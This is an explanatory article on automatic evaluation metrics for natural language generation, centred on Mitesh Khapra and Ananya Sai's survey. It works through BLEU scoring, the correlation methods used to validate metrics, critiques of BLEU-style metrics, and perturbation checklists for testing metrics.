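# Mitesh Khapra's survey and critique of evaluation metrics for natural language generation

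## What automatic metrics do, and how BLEU scores a sentence

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by a machine, as in translation, summarization, dialogue or image captioning. An automatic metric is a program that scores this text, usually by comparing it with text a person wrote for the same input. Researchers use the scores to choose between versions of a system and to report progress. Both uses make sense only if a higher score means better text.

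Mitesh Khapra, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and its language-technology lab AI4Bharat, co-wrote two papers on whether it does. Ananya Sai is the first author of both. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2023) classifies the existing metrics and collects the criticism of them. A 55-page preprint appeared in 2020, and the 39-page journal version appeared in the March 2023 issue of *ACM Computing Surveys*. The preprint's abstract lists a discussion of how researchers evaluate the metrics themselves and a set of recommendations. The journal's abstract doesn't mention that discussion, and it lists "promising future directions" instead of recommendations. In June 2021 Khapra and Sai taught much of the same material at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in *A Tutorial on Evaluation Metrics used in Natural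 Language Generation* (Khapra and Sai, 2021). *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021), presented at the EMNLP conference that November, describes a way to test metrics by damaging good text on purpose. Khapra is the last of its five authors.

### Why researchers do not simply ask people

The survey treats human rating as the ideal way to evaluate a system. But careful rating is slow, and quick rating misses most of the errors a careful reader finds. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional linguists mark errors in English-to-Russian translations. The linguists took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment (here a paragraph), against 34 seconds in the standard campaign of WMT, the annual machine translation conference. The linguists also found about seven times as many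 errors, 4.66 per segment against 0.65. They worked under a more detailed protocol, which could explain some of the gap. But a control group of bilingual evaluators, working in nearly the same set-up as the WMT campaign, took 2.46 minutes and found 3.34 errors per segment. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from who does the rating and how long they spend on it.

Paying people to rate translations carefully is expensive. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Beyond Prompts* the time and money needed to rate 10,000 translated segments once. Professional experts need roughly 3,542 hours and cost $48,920. Bilingual raters without translation training cost about $6,500. A large language model that rates each segment in a single call costs between $20 and $385, depending on the model. An older metric that counts matching words costs almost nothing, so a team can run it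 after every change to its system.

### Hypothesis, reference, context and criterion

The *hypothesis* is the text under evaluation. The *context* is the input the system generated it from, such as a source sentence, a document, an image or the conversation so far. A *reference* is a text, usually human-written, that evaluators take as a correct output and compare with the hypothesis. A *criterion* is one quality that people rate separately. Fluency (correct grammar and word choice) matters in every task, but the other criteria vary by task.

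When a system generates questions, people also rate answerability, which is whether the context contains the answer. One of the survey's examples uses a small knowledge base on the film *Blade Runner* that lists its director, writers, actors, release year and some tags. "What role does Harrison Ford play in the movie Blade Runner?" is a fluent question about the right film, but the knowledge base can't answer it because it lists actors without their roles. It can answer a question about the release year. A metric that checks for familiar words could give the two questions similar scores.

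Data-to-text systems turn database records into prose, and the criteria for judging them include coverage (whether the text includes the facts in the data) and faithfulness (whether it gets them right). The survey's example is a record for John E Blaha, a fighter pilot born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942. A sentence that leaves out San Antonio fails on coverage. If a sentence includes every fact but gives the birth month as July, it fails on faithfulness, and raters should mark it lower than one that omits the date.

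Dialogue adds another difficulty because one remark can have many acceptable replies. After a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, "Start your timer, here we go" and an admission that it was a joke are both good replies, but they share almost no words, and a single reference can contain only one of them.

*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* reports that human scores on different criteria often fail to correlate in existing datasets for six tasks. In data-to-text generation, the correlation between fluency and coverage is very low. A single score per text therefore cannot represent all the criteria.

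### The survey's classification of metrics

Sai and colleagues first divide metrics by what they compare. A context-free metric uses only the hypothesis and its references. Both are text in every task, so the same program can score translations, captions and summaries. A context-dependent metric also uses the input, which usually ties it to one task because inputs differ between tasks, such as a source sentence in translation and a photograph in captioning.

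Each group contains trained metrics, which have parameters fitted specifically for evaluation, often to human ratings, and untrained metrics, which apply a fixed formula. The survey also divides the untrained context-free metrics by whether they compare words, characters or embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar lists.

| Class | Example | What the example does |
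|---|---|---|
| Context-free, untrained, words | BLEU | Counts word sequences that hypothesis and reference share |
| Context-free, untrained, characters | chrF | Does the same with sequences of characters |
| Context-free, untrained, embeddings | BERTScore | Pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text |
| Context-free, trained | BLEURT | Predicts a human rating from hypothesis and reference |
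| Context-dependent, untrained | PARENT | Checks a text against both the reference and the source table |
| Context-dependent, trained | RUBER | Scores a reply in the light of the preceding conversation |

The survey uses "trained" more narrowly than is common. BERTScore takes its embeddings from BERT, a trained language model, but the survey classifies it as untrained because its scoring formula was not fitted to human judgments. The broader term *learned metric* covers any metric built on a trained language model, including BERTScore, BLEURT, and COMET, a translation metric that also uses the source sentence.

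A metric based on *n-grams* (runs of *n* consecutive words) counts only exact matches between the two texts, so "canine" does not match "dog". A learned metric computes its score from embeddings of the texts, so a paraphrase can also raise the score.

The survey counts about 10 metrics in use from 2002 to 2014 and at least 36 new ones proposed since 2015. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) found 283 metric names in papers from two conference series, but BLEU and ROUGE, a related metric from summarization, were still predominant. Comparing text with a human-written reference is still the most common approach, according to Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), although the expense of writing references has encouraged metrics that don't need them.

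### BLEU, step by step

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) was introduced in 2002 to evaluate translations. It measures in three steps how much of the hypothesis also occurs in the references.

BLEU first computes *clipped n-gram precision*, the share of n-grams in the hypothesis that also occur in a reference, with a cap on how many times each n-gram can count. Without the cap, a hypothesis that repeated "the" seven times would score 7/7 against any reference containing the word. The cap is the highest number of times the n-gram occurs in any one reference, so if "the" occurs twice in one reference and once in another, the precision falls to 2/7. BLEU does this separately for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄.

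Next, BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. Long n-grams are harder to match than short ones, so p₄ is usually the lowest of the four and pulls the result down. If any of the four is zero, the score is zero.

The last step is the *brevity penalty*. Precision looks only at what the hypothesis contains, so a system could do well by producing a few safe words and stopping. If the hypothesis is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies the result by e^(1 − r/h), where r is the length of the reference and h the length of the hypothesis, both in words. Otherwise the penalty is 1 and changes nothing. The full formula, with equal weights for the four precisions, is

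BLEU-4 = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU-2 stops at word pairs and takes a square root instead.

### A worked example

The survey gives a reference translation, "The grapefruit is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved", and two hypotheses to compare with it. One is identical except that "my most loved fruit" becomes "my most expensive fruit", a plain mistranslation. The other, "Grapefruit is my favorite fruit, but banana is her most beloved", keeps the meaning and changes the wording. We calculated the scores below ourselves, on lower-cased text without punctuation.

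| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Penalty | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation ("expensive") | 13/14 | 11/13 | 9/12 | 7/11 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Good translation ("favorite") | 9/11 | 6/10 | 3/9 | 1/8 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The wrong translation has 14 words, like the reference, and 13 of them match. It loses only the n-gram matches that involve "expensive": one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four. The four precisions multiply to 0.375, whose fourth root is 0.78.

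The good translation uses "favorite" where the reference has "most loved" and "beloved" where it has "loved", and it omits both articles. Only one of its eight four-word sequences, "banana is her most", also appears in the reference. The geometric mean is 0.38. The sentence has 11 words to the reference's 14, so the penalty is e^(1 − 14/11), or 0.76, and the final score is 0.29. Even without the penalty, the good translation would score less than half as much as the wrong one. An edit lowers the score according to how many n-grams it breaks, regardless of how much it changes the meaning. The survey's wider case against BLEU and related metrics starts from failures of this kind.

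### From one sentence to a test set

BLEU's designers did not intend it for single sentences, so the example illustrates the formula more than its normal use. The standard procedure totals the matches and the n-grams separately over every hypothesis in a test set, then divides the first total by the second. If the two translations above made up a whole test set, p₁ would be 22/25 and the pooled BLEU-4 would be 0.56, slightly above the 0.54 average of the two sentence scores.

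If the good translation had ended "but banana is her favorite", no run of four words would match, p₄ would be zero, and a correct translation would score zero. Pooling prevents this in a test set of a thousand sentences, because the zero count is added to the matches from other sentences. For single sentences, researchers use smoothed versions of the formula, which keep one zero count from making the whole score zero.

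As a side effect, pooling gives longer sentences more weight. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) shows this for a simplified BLEU with a single precision. If sentence i has mᵢ matches among wᵢ n-grams, the pooled score is the sum of all the mᵢ divided by the sum of all the wᵢ. This equals an average of the sentence ratios mᵢ/wᵢ, weighted by sentence length. A plain average would count every sentence equally, but Cavalin and colleagues found it used for BLEU in only one of the 345 papers they inspected.

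They still recommend it, because on data from the 2023 WMT metrics task the averaged scores agreed better with human ratings than the pooled ones did. The algebra is sound, but the experimental results should be treated with caution. As a check, they also computed pooled BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set and took the mean. This mean should be close to the ordinary pooled score, but across the 492 system outputs the ordinary scores averaged 0.29 and the resampled ones 0.43, and the two correlated at only 0.53. So large a gap looks more like an error in the computation than a property of pooling.

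## The survey's case against BLEU-style metrics, and its recommendations

A metric can misjudge one sentence and still be useful if its scores usually agree with human ratings. Sai and colleagues collected the studies that checked this and grouped their criticisms into five categories: the metrics correlate poorly with human judgment, their scores are hard to interpret, they favour some kinds of system, they transfer badly from one task to another, and they miss nuances within a task. Most of the studies concern BLEU and other early metrics such as ROUGE, METEOR and NIST, because researchers use those most. Sai and colleagues also plotted yearly citations of the main metrics, marked the years of the major critiques, and found no effect on adoption.

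### How researchers check a metric against people

To test a metric, researchers collect human ratings and metric scores for the same outputs and calculate how closely the two sets agree. They can do this at segment level, one sentence or paragraph at a time, or at system level, with one overall score per system. Three correlation coefficients are common, and all run from −1 to +1.

*Pearson's* coefficient is high when the points lie close to a straight line, so the size of each difference matters. *Spearman's* is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks, and it reaches 1 whenever both scorers put everything in the same order. *Kendall's tau* looks at pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if both scorers prefer the same member and discordant if they prefer opposite ones:

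τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

With no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the two scorers agree on 70% of pairs.

The choice of coefficient can decide the verdict. Take five invented systems:

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 30 |
| B | 72 | 31 |
| C | 71 | 32 |
| D | 70 | 33 |
| E | 20 | 10 |

The metric reverses the order of the four good systems and ranks only E correctly. Spearman's coefficient is 0 and Kendall's tau is −0.2, but Pearson's is 0.99 because E lies so far from the others that it almost determines the fitted line by itself. Without E, Pearson's coefficient is −1.

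Rank measures have a different weakness, which is that they ignore how far apart the systems are. Systems A to D are one point apart, which could easily be noise in the human ratings, yet Kendall's tau counts a reversal of A and B as heavily as a reversal of A and E. Sai and colleagues explain that because many real systems are this close, the WMT organisers switched to Pearson's coefficient in 2014 for comparing systems. For single segments, they used a variant of Kendall's tau that ignores any pair whose human ratings are less than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale. Analysis of the 2019 WMT results also showed that correlations become unreliable if all the systems in a comparison are good.

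A separate difficulty arises when two metrics are compared with each other. Suppose that one correlates with 500 human ratings at 0.72 and another at 0.70. Each figure differs significantly from zero, but that doesn't establish that the first metric is better. Williams's test asks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, given that both metrics scored the same outputs. If r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the two metrics' correlations with people, r₁₂ their correlation with each other, and n the number of outputs, the test statistic is

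t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₃ + r₂₃)²(1 − r₁₂)³]

where K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃. In the example, t is 0.73 if the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.5, and 2.04 if they correlate at 0.95. The usual threshold is about 1.96, so the lead of 0.02 is significant only in the second case. Metrics that nearly always move together leave less room for an accidental gap.

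### Poor correlation, and the defence of BLEU

One of the earliest studies in the survey found that BLEU, NIST and three other metrics correlated negatively with human ratings of fluency. The survey also tabulates nine studies that found poor correlations in dialogue, image captioning, summarization, data-to-text generation, question generation and question answering. The correlations for a single metric vary a good deal between studies, perhaps because researchers collected the ratings differently or ran the metric with different settings.

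Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, is a critic of BLEU but also gives the most careful defence of it, in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018). He gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. He treated BLEU like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as viral load in a trial of an AIDS drug, which is worth using only if it predicts the outcome that matters. He therefore borrowed thresholds from medical research and called a correlation high from 0.85, medium from 0.70 and low below that. Comparisons of whole translation systems mostly had medium or high correlations, but correlations were poor for single translations and for other kinds of text generation.

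Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU as its designers proposed, to help developers of translation systems weed out bad ideas quickly. It does not support using BLEU for other tasks, for single texts, or as a paper's main evidence that one system is better than another. Even for translation systems, the correlations were unstable. In the WMT evaluations of German-to-English news translation, Spearman's coefficient was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English-to-German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Almost all of the 34 papers compared BLEU with ratings and rankings, which are stand-ins for usefulness. The one paper that compared systems' BLEU scores with task performance found only low or negative correlations.

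Khapra and Sai later ran a study of this kind on languages that earlier work had neglected. In *IndicMT Eval*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022) had seven systems translate 200 English sentences into five Indian languages, which gave 7,000 translations. Bilingual experts marked up to five errors in each translation, and its score was 25 minus penalties based on the type and severity of those errors. The team turned to experts after crowdworkers produced inconsistent annotations in pilots. The table compares BLEU-4 with COMET-MQM, a version of the learned metric COMET.

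| Language | Segment-level tau, BLEU-4 | Segment-level tau, COMET-MQM | System-level Pearson, BLEU-4 | System-level Pearson, COMET-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 0.215 | 0.360 | 0.914 | 0.932 |
| Hindi | 0.171 | 0.370 | 0.651 | 0.759 |
| Malayalam | 0.246 | 0.392 | 0.772 | 0.953 |
| Marathi | 0.103 | 0.459 | 0.793 | 0.991 |
| Tamil | 0.168 | 0.432 | 0.598 | 0.892 |

At segment level, BLEU-4 averages 0.181 and COMET-MQM 0.402. If ties are ignored, BLEU-4 orders about 59% of pairs as the experts do and COMET-MQM about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two experts who scored the same translations agreed at between 0.52 and 0.61, so COMET-MQM agrees with the experts less than they agree with each other.

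At system level, BLEU-4 looks far better, with Pearson correlations from 0.60 to 0.91. But these are based on only seven systems (six for Gujarati, where one system's output was unintelligible). With seven points, a Pearson correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and BLEU-4's correlations for Hindi and Tamil don't. Even a significant correlation can be misleading. For Marathi, BLEU-4's Pearson correlation is 0.79, but its Kendall's tau is only 0.143, which means that it ordered just 12 of the 21 pairs of systems correctly. A few weak systems could produce a high Pearson correlation despite such poor ordering, as system E does in the invented example. COMET-MQM ordered 20 of the 21 pairs correctly.

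Learned metrics have not won every comparison since. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured system-level agreement with *soft pairwise accuracy*. This compares a metric's scores with human ratings on every pair of systems and accounts for how much confidence each gives that one system is better. Across 14 language pairs, BLEU reached 0.770 and a 2022 version of COMET 0.709. GPT-4.1, a general language model, scored highest, at 0.849. A deliberately uninformed metric, which scores a translation using only the source text, got 0.509. At segment level, the reference-based metrics YiSi-1 (which compares embeddings, like BERTScore), chrF and BERTScore took the top three places.

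Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and cannot fully explain it. They note that the 2025 texts were longer and harder than before, with fewer segments per language pair and a wider range of languages. The pattern seems not to have lasted. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces figures from the 2026 WMT findings for eight language pairs, in which every evaluator built on a large language model scored clearly higher than chrF and COMET. Still, chrF, which simply counts matching characters, was not far behind at ranking whole translation systems, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.890 against 0.924 for the best entrant.

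### What a score stands for

Most metrics combine all the criteria into one number. In an example from Sai and colleagues, a developer whose translation system gets a BLEU score of 0.3 can't tell from the score whether to work on the fluency of the output or its fidelity to the source.

The same score can also cover texts of very different quality. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn demonstrated this in 2006 with an argument that works on the wrong grapefruit translation. BLEU counts matching n-grams without regard to where they occur in the sentence. The translation has 13 word pairs, and the two that contain "expensive" are missing from the reference. Cutting the sentence at those two points gives three pieces:

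- "the grapefruit is my most"
- "expensive"
- "fruit but the banana is her most loved"

Three pieces can go in six orders. Every order keeps the matching pairs inside the pieces, and no new join creates a pair found in the reference. In all six, 13 of 14 words and 11 of 13 pairs match, so BLEU-2 is about 0.89. "Fruit but the banana is her most loved expensive the grapefruit is my most" scores as high as the original sentence, and far above the good translation's 0.53. Longer n-grams don't distinguish the orders either, because any run of three or four words that crosses a join contains an unmatched pair and so can't match. BLEU-4 is 0.78 in every order.

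The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of pieces, and a sentence split into ten pieces has more than 3.6 million. An output can therefore get much better or worse without any change in BLEU. Translation systems seldom produce scrambles like these, though, so the argument doesn't show that a typical output with a high score is nonsense.

Scores from learned metrics are also hard to interpret. In *IndicMT Eval*, the human scores for Tamil covered the whole scale, but scores from embedding-based metrics clustered near the top of their range, and BLEU scores fell almost entirely in the lower half. A score of 0.9 from an embedding-based metric could therefore belong to a good translation or a poor one, even if the metric ranks translations fairly well.

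### Bias

Metrics can also favour a particular kind of system. Sai and colleagues cite evidence that BLEU favoured translation systems built on n-gram statistics over systems built on hand-written rules. Reiter could not confirm this in his review, because many of the papers did not specify what technology their systems used.

Learned metrics have a newer version of the problem, since developers can tune a translation system to score higher on them. To examine the effect of this tuning, Lavie and colleagues recomputed their system-level results on a selection of systems. COMET's accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, about the same as BLEU's 0.769. Much of COMET's surprising deficit in 2025 may therefore have come from systems tuned to score well on similar metrics.

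A different fault turned up in ADEM, a trained metric that scores dialogue replies from 1 to 5. Sai, Khapra and colleagues examined it in 2019. They found that its scores stayed in a narrow band around the median whether or not the reply was relevant. The survey gives ADEM's formula, which helps to explain why:

score = (cᵀMp + rᵀNp − α) / β

Here c, r and p are lists of numbers that represent the conversation, the reference reply and the reply under evaluation. M and N are matrices fitted to human ratings, and α and β only rescale the result. For a given conversation and reference, the score depends only on p, so replies with nearly the same p get nearly the same score. The 2019 study found that ADEM's representations of different replies lay very close together, with no clear separation between relevant and irrelevant ones. Fitting a metric to human ratings therefore does not guarantee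 that its scores will separate good text from bad.

### New tasks and missed details

BLEU was designed for translation, where acceptable outputs usually resemble each other, but researchers then applied it to tasks where they don't. In question generation, for example, a question is useful only if someone can answer it. Nema and Khapra showed in 2018 that BLEU, ROUGE-L, NIST and METEOR all correlated poorly with human judgments on their three question-generation datasets.

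The survey gives the example "who director of Titanic?", which is ungrammatical but clear enough to answer. Suppose the reference is "Who was the director of Titanic?" The ungrammatical question scores 0.50 on BLEU-2. "Who was the director of?" scores 0.82 because it lacks only one word and all its word pairs match, even though nobody can answer it. BLEU gives the film's name the same weight as "was" or "the".

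A metric can miss a whole class of errors even in the task it was made for. Sai and colleagues cite work on English-to-Hindi translation that lists differences between the two languages, including lexical and stylistic ones, that BLEU does not capture. Other critics found that none of the usual summarization metrics checked for factual errors.

The errors a metric misses seem to depend on the task. In *IndicMT Eval*, most metrics' scores matched the experts' judgments better on translations with only accuracy errors than on those with only fluency errors. In a data-to-text study that the survey cites, most metrics reliably tracked human judgments of fluency but not of adequacy or correctness. A developer therefore can't assume that a metric's strengths in one task will hold in another.

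### The five recommendations and what became of them

The preprint of the survey recommends a common code base for metrics, more datasets of human judgments, metrics that use the context of a particular task, scores that people can interpret, and robust benchmarks for testing metrics.

Translation researchers have largely adopted common code. Lavie and colleagues calculated BLEU and chrF with SacreBLEU, a standard implementation, and published the settings. They also put the data for their score-prediction and error-marking tasks into a public code base so other teams can test new metrics under the same conditions.

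Datasets have grown much larger, again mostly in translation. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the human evaluation released by WMT in 2026 contains 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. But the survey asked for a separate score on each criterion, which this release doesn't provide. Annotators marked each error as major or minor, but the field for error type is always empty. *IndicMT Eval* is smaller but records error types. The paper also used its data to train a version of COMET for Indian languages, which raised the average segment-level tau from 0.367 to 0.393 on held-out data.

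Context-dependent metrics are now common in research on evaluation. The WMT 2025 organisers list nine of the eleven main entries in the score-prediction task as working without a reference. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, supports moving further in this direction, arguing that comparing a system's output with a person's text no longer makes sense if the system may write better than the person. References still provide useful information, however. In the 2025 task, one evaluator built on a reasoning model averaged 0.698 with references and 0.666 without them.

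Researchers who build text generators have been slower to change. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and checked samples by hand. BLEU appears in 81.5% of the translation papers. Since 2022, COMET has been the second most common metric in papers devoted only to translation, so researchers have mostly used it alongside BLEU. BLEU is also still the most common automatic metric in dialogue, where the case against n-gram matching is strongest. In medicine, *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) found ROUGE in 74 of 113 articles and BLEU in 60. The larger change is the use of language models as judges, which Yang and colleagues found in 46% of the 2025 papers, compared with 43% for human evaluation.

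Researchers have made the least progress on interpretable scores. One approach is to have the metric mark the errors it finds, as a human annotator would. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automatic systems at WMT in 2025 scored 9–13% on a measure of overlap with human error marks, while human annotators scored 47%. Even the human figure is low, so part of the difficulty is deciding exactly where an error begins and ends. Researchers could also make existing scores clearer by naming the criterion each metric is supposed to measure. In a sample of 50 papers that Yang and colleagues annotated by hand, only 21–36% of metric mentions named the criterion.

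Every year since 2022, WMT has invited *challenge sets*, which are benchmarks that try to break metrics. According to WMT (2026), one group of researchers wrote examples that they expected metrics to score wrongly, the developers of the metrics scored them, and the first group analysed the results. The 2025 sets exposed metrics that gave good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, and metrics with a systematic gender bias. In 2019, Sai, Khapra and colleagues tested ADEM in a similar way by jumbling or reversing the words of replies and removing punctuation to see whether the score changed. Their 2021 perturbation checklist extends the idea to six tasks and ties each alteration to a single criterion.

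## How to test a metric with a perturbation checklist

A correlation shows how closely a metric agrees with people across a dataset, but not which errors it misses. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* describes a more direct test, in which the tester damages a good text in one known respect and compares the drop in the metric's score with the drop that people consider fair. The idea comes from CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software by making small changes to the input and checking that the output changes as expected. Khapra and his co-authors apply it to metrics in five steps.

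### Step 1: check whether one score can be enough

A single score can represent all the criteria if texts that do well on one nearly always do well on the others. To check whether they do, the team used existing human ratings to calculate Kendall's tau between pairs of criteria in each task. Most of the correlations were low or moderate. The highest was 0.76, between interestingness and enjoyability in dialogue, and even those two ratings would rank about one in eight pairs of replies in opposite orders, ignoring ties. Experts' ratings on different criteria correlated less than crowdworkers' did. Crowdworkers may form one general impression of a text and repeat it for every criterion, which would make the criteria look more alike than they are.

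The paper treats translation as an exception. Fluency and adequacy (how well the translation conveys the meaning of the source) correlate at 0.69 there, which supports using a single score. But this figure comes from a 2015 study and is a Pearson coefficient, which usually comes out higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. If two sets of ratings follow a joint normal distribution, the conversion is

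τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

so a Pearson correlation of 0.69 corresponds to a tau of about 0.48. Real ratings are seldom exactly normal, but on this estimate translation looks much less exceptional.

Newer data also weaken the case for one translation score. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, sorted the errors that experts had marked in WMT translations from 2023 and 2024 into adequacy and fluency errors, then ranked the translation systems on each. The two rankings disagreed on 26–33% of system pairs, depending on the dataset (a tau between 0.33 and 0.49). On those pairs, a metric that gives one score can agree with only one of the two rankings.

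A combined human score has the same limitation. It adds the two kinds of penalty together, so the overall ranking mostly follows whichever criterion varies more between the systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, express this as a balance parameter:

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

In the 2023 English-to-German data, the variances were 0.31 and 0.06, so β is about 0.84 and adequacy dominates. With a different selection of systems, fluency could dominate. To correct for this, Shayegh and Kazemi choose a value of β and then weight the systems as equally as possible while still producing that value.

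A theoretical result may explain why fluency and adequacy correlated better in the past. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) considers the best accuracy any translation system could reach while keeping its output at least as natural as some chosen level. Raising that level rules systems out and adds none, so the best achievable accuracy can only fall or stay the same. A weak system is far from this limit, so its accuracy and naturalness can rise together. Near the limit, improving one means losing some of the other. For example, "My teacher is nice" is a natural translation of the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. The argument that the two goals conflict depends on natural English being the same whatever language the text was translated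 from, which seems reasonable because readers compare a translation with other English.

### Step 2: write templates for one criterion each

A *perturbation template* is a rule that changes a good text in one chosen way. The team wrote 34 of them by hand, for 18 criteria in six tasks. An *invariant template* changes the wording but not the quality, so the score should not fall. Without these, a metric could do well on the test by lowering its score after every change. The table shows five kinds of edit, illustrated with invented sentences.

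| Criterion | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Drop stop words (very common words such as "the") | The grapefruit is my most loved fruit | Grapefruit loved fruit |
| Fluency | Jumble the words | Who was the director of Titanic? | Was of the Titanic director who? |
| Adequacy, in translation | Add a negation | The banana is her most loved | The banana is not her most loved |
| Correctness, in image captioning | Change the gender | A man is riding a horse | A woman is riding a horse |
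| None (invariant) | Swap in a synonym | The film was released in 1982 | The movie was released in 1982 |

Writing templates takes time, which Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list as a drawback of the method in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022). They tried to automate the search for weaknesses with three existing programs that replace words to fool a language model. The programs were supposed to keep a translation's meaning while moving its metric score from the top third to the bottom third. Members of the team checked a sample of the successful attacks and judged that only about 9% had preserved the meaning. One program had turned "It is simply too early for that" into "It is simply too after for that", which deserves a lower score. Hand-written rules take longer to write, but the tester knows what they are supposed to change.

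### Step 3: apply the templates to reference texts

A program then applies each template to references from public datasets. If a template cannot change a sentence, such as a caption with no gendered word, the team drops that sentence from the test.

Dropping unchanged texts is important. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, ran a small study of this type on a language-model judge, a large language model prompted to compare texts. One edit alters numbers and another removes capitalised or name-like words. The number edit would leave a text without digits unchanged, and Hindi and Arabic, two of the study's four languages, have no capital letters. Yet the reported total of 200 judgments per language includes every text under every edit, so some of the comparisons may have been between identical texts. *MAWILE* (2026), a workbench for testing judges, guards against this by requiring a specification for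 each edit of where it applies, how the verdict should change and what checks the edited text needs.

According to the instructions for the *EvalEval* code (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021), the tester gives the metric a reference and a perturbed copy of it. The unperturbed sentence is identical to the reference, so a metric such as BLEU gives it a perfect score. This makes the effect of the edit easy to isolate. In normal use, however, the hypothesis already differs from the reference before any error is added, and a metric could react differently to the error.

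### Step 4: ask people how much each edit matters

Fifteen annotators rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much the score should change after each kind of edit. When the team split them into two groups, the groups' ratings agreed at 0.79, which is fairly good given how much people differ over, for example, whether a missing article is trivial.

The annotators gave one penalty per template, which spared them from rating every sentence produced by applying 34 templates to thousands of references. The tester averages the change in the metric's score over the dataset and compares it with the template's penalty.

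### Step 5: calculate the deviation score

The *deviation score* is the change in the human score minus the change in the metric's score:

deviation = (h(perturbed) − h(original)) − (f(perturbed) − f(original))

h is the human score and f is the metric's score, both converted to a common scale on which a penalty of 9 out of 10 becomes a change of −0.90. The following figures are invented.

| Edit | Change in human score | Change in metric's score | Deviation score |
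|---|---|---|---|
| Added negation | −0.90 | −0.05 | −0.85 |
| Synonym swap | 0 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

After the negation, people lower their score by 0.90 because the sentence now states the opposite, but the metric's score falls by only 0.05. The deviation is −0.90 − (−0.05) = −0.85, and the negative sign means the metric under-reacts. After the synonym swap, people leave their score unchanged and the metric's score falls by 0.40, so the deviation is 0 − (−0.40) = +0.40 and the metric over-reacts. A deviation of zero means both scores change by the same amount.

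BLEU-2 makes both mistakes on the example sentences in step 2. Adding "not" to the banana sentence lowers the score from 1 to 0.76, and replacing "film" with "movie" lowers the score from 1 to 0.71, so BLEU-2 penalizes the harmless edit more than the one that reverses the meaning. With the same invented human penalties, the deviations are −0.66 and +0.29.

### Where the procedure can go wrong

A single penalty per template hides differences between sentences. Suppose half of the changes to numbers in a dataset are trivial and half are serious, so that people would take off 0.1 for a trivial change and 0.9 for a serious one. The annotators might settle on 0.5 for the template. A metric that takes off 0.5 every time would then have a deviation of zero, although it is wrong by 0.4 on every sentence.

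Sentence length also affects the result. The banana sentence has six words, and adding "not" lowers its BLEU-2 score by 0.24. In the 14-word sentence "The grapefruit is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved", adding "not" before "her" lowers the score by only 0.11. The same metric could get quite different deviation scores on a dataset of short captions than on one of long news sentences.

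It is also unclear what the penalties measure. The paper states that annotators judged the change in meaning, which is an odd thing to ask about a fluency error because a sentence with jumbled words or a wrong verb ending may still be easy to understand. The project page for *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* gives the question as "how much would they lower their score seeing such an anomaly?", which suits every criterion. If annotators did judge the change in meaning, the penalties for fluency errors are probably too low, and metrics that lower scores by the right amount for those errors would seem to lower them too much.

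Another difficulty is that some metrics use only a small part of their scale, as the embedding-based ones did on the Tamil translations in *IndicMT Eval*. Suppose a metric gives good texts about 0.95 and terrible ones about 0.85. Its score can drop by only about 0.10, so it will seem to penalise every serious error too little, even if it scores the damaged text lower every time. Khapra's team normalised all the scores, which handles differences in units or limits. But the problem remains if the normalisation uses a metric's theoretical range instead of the range of its actual scores.

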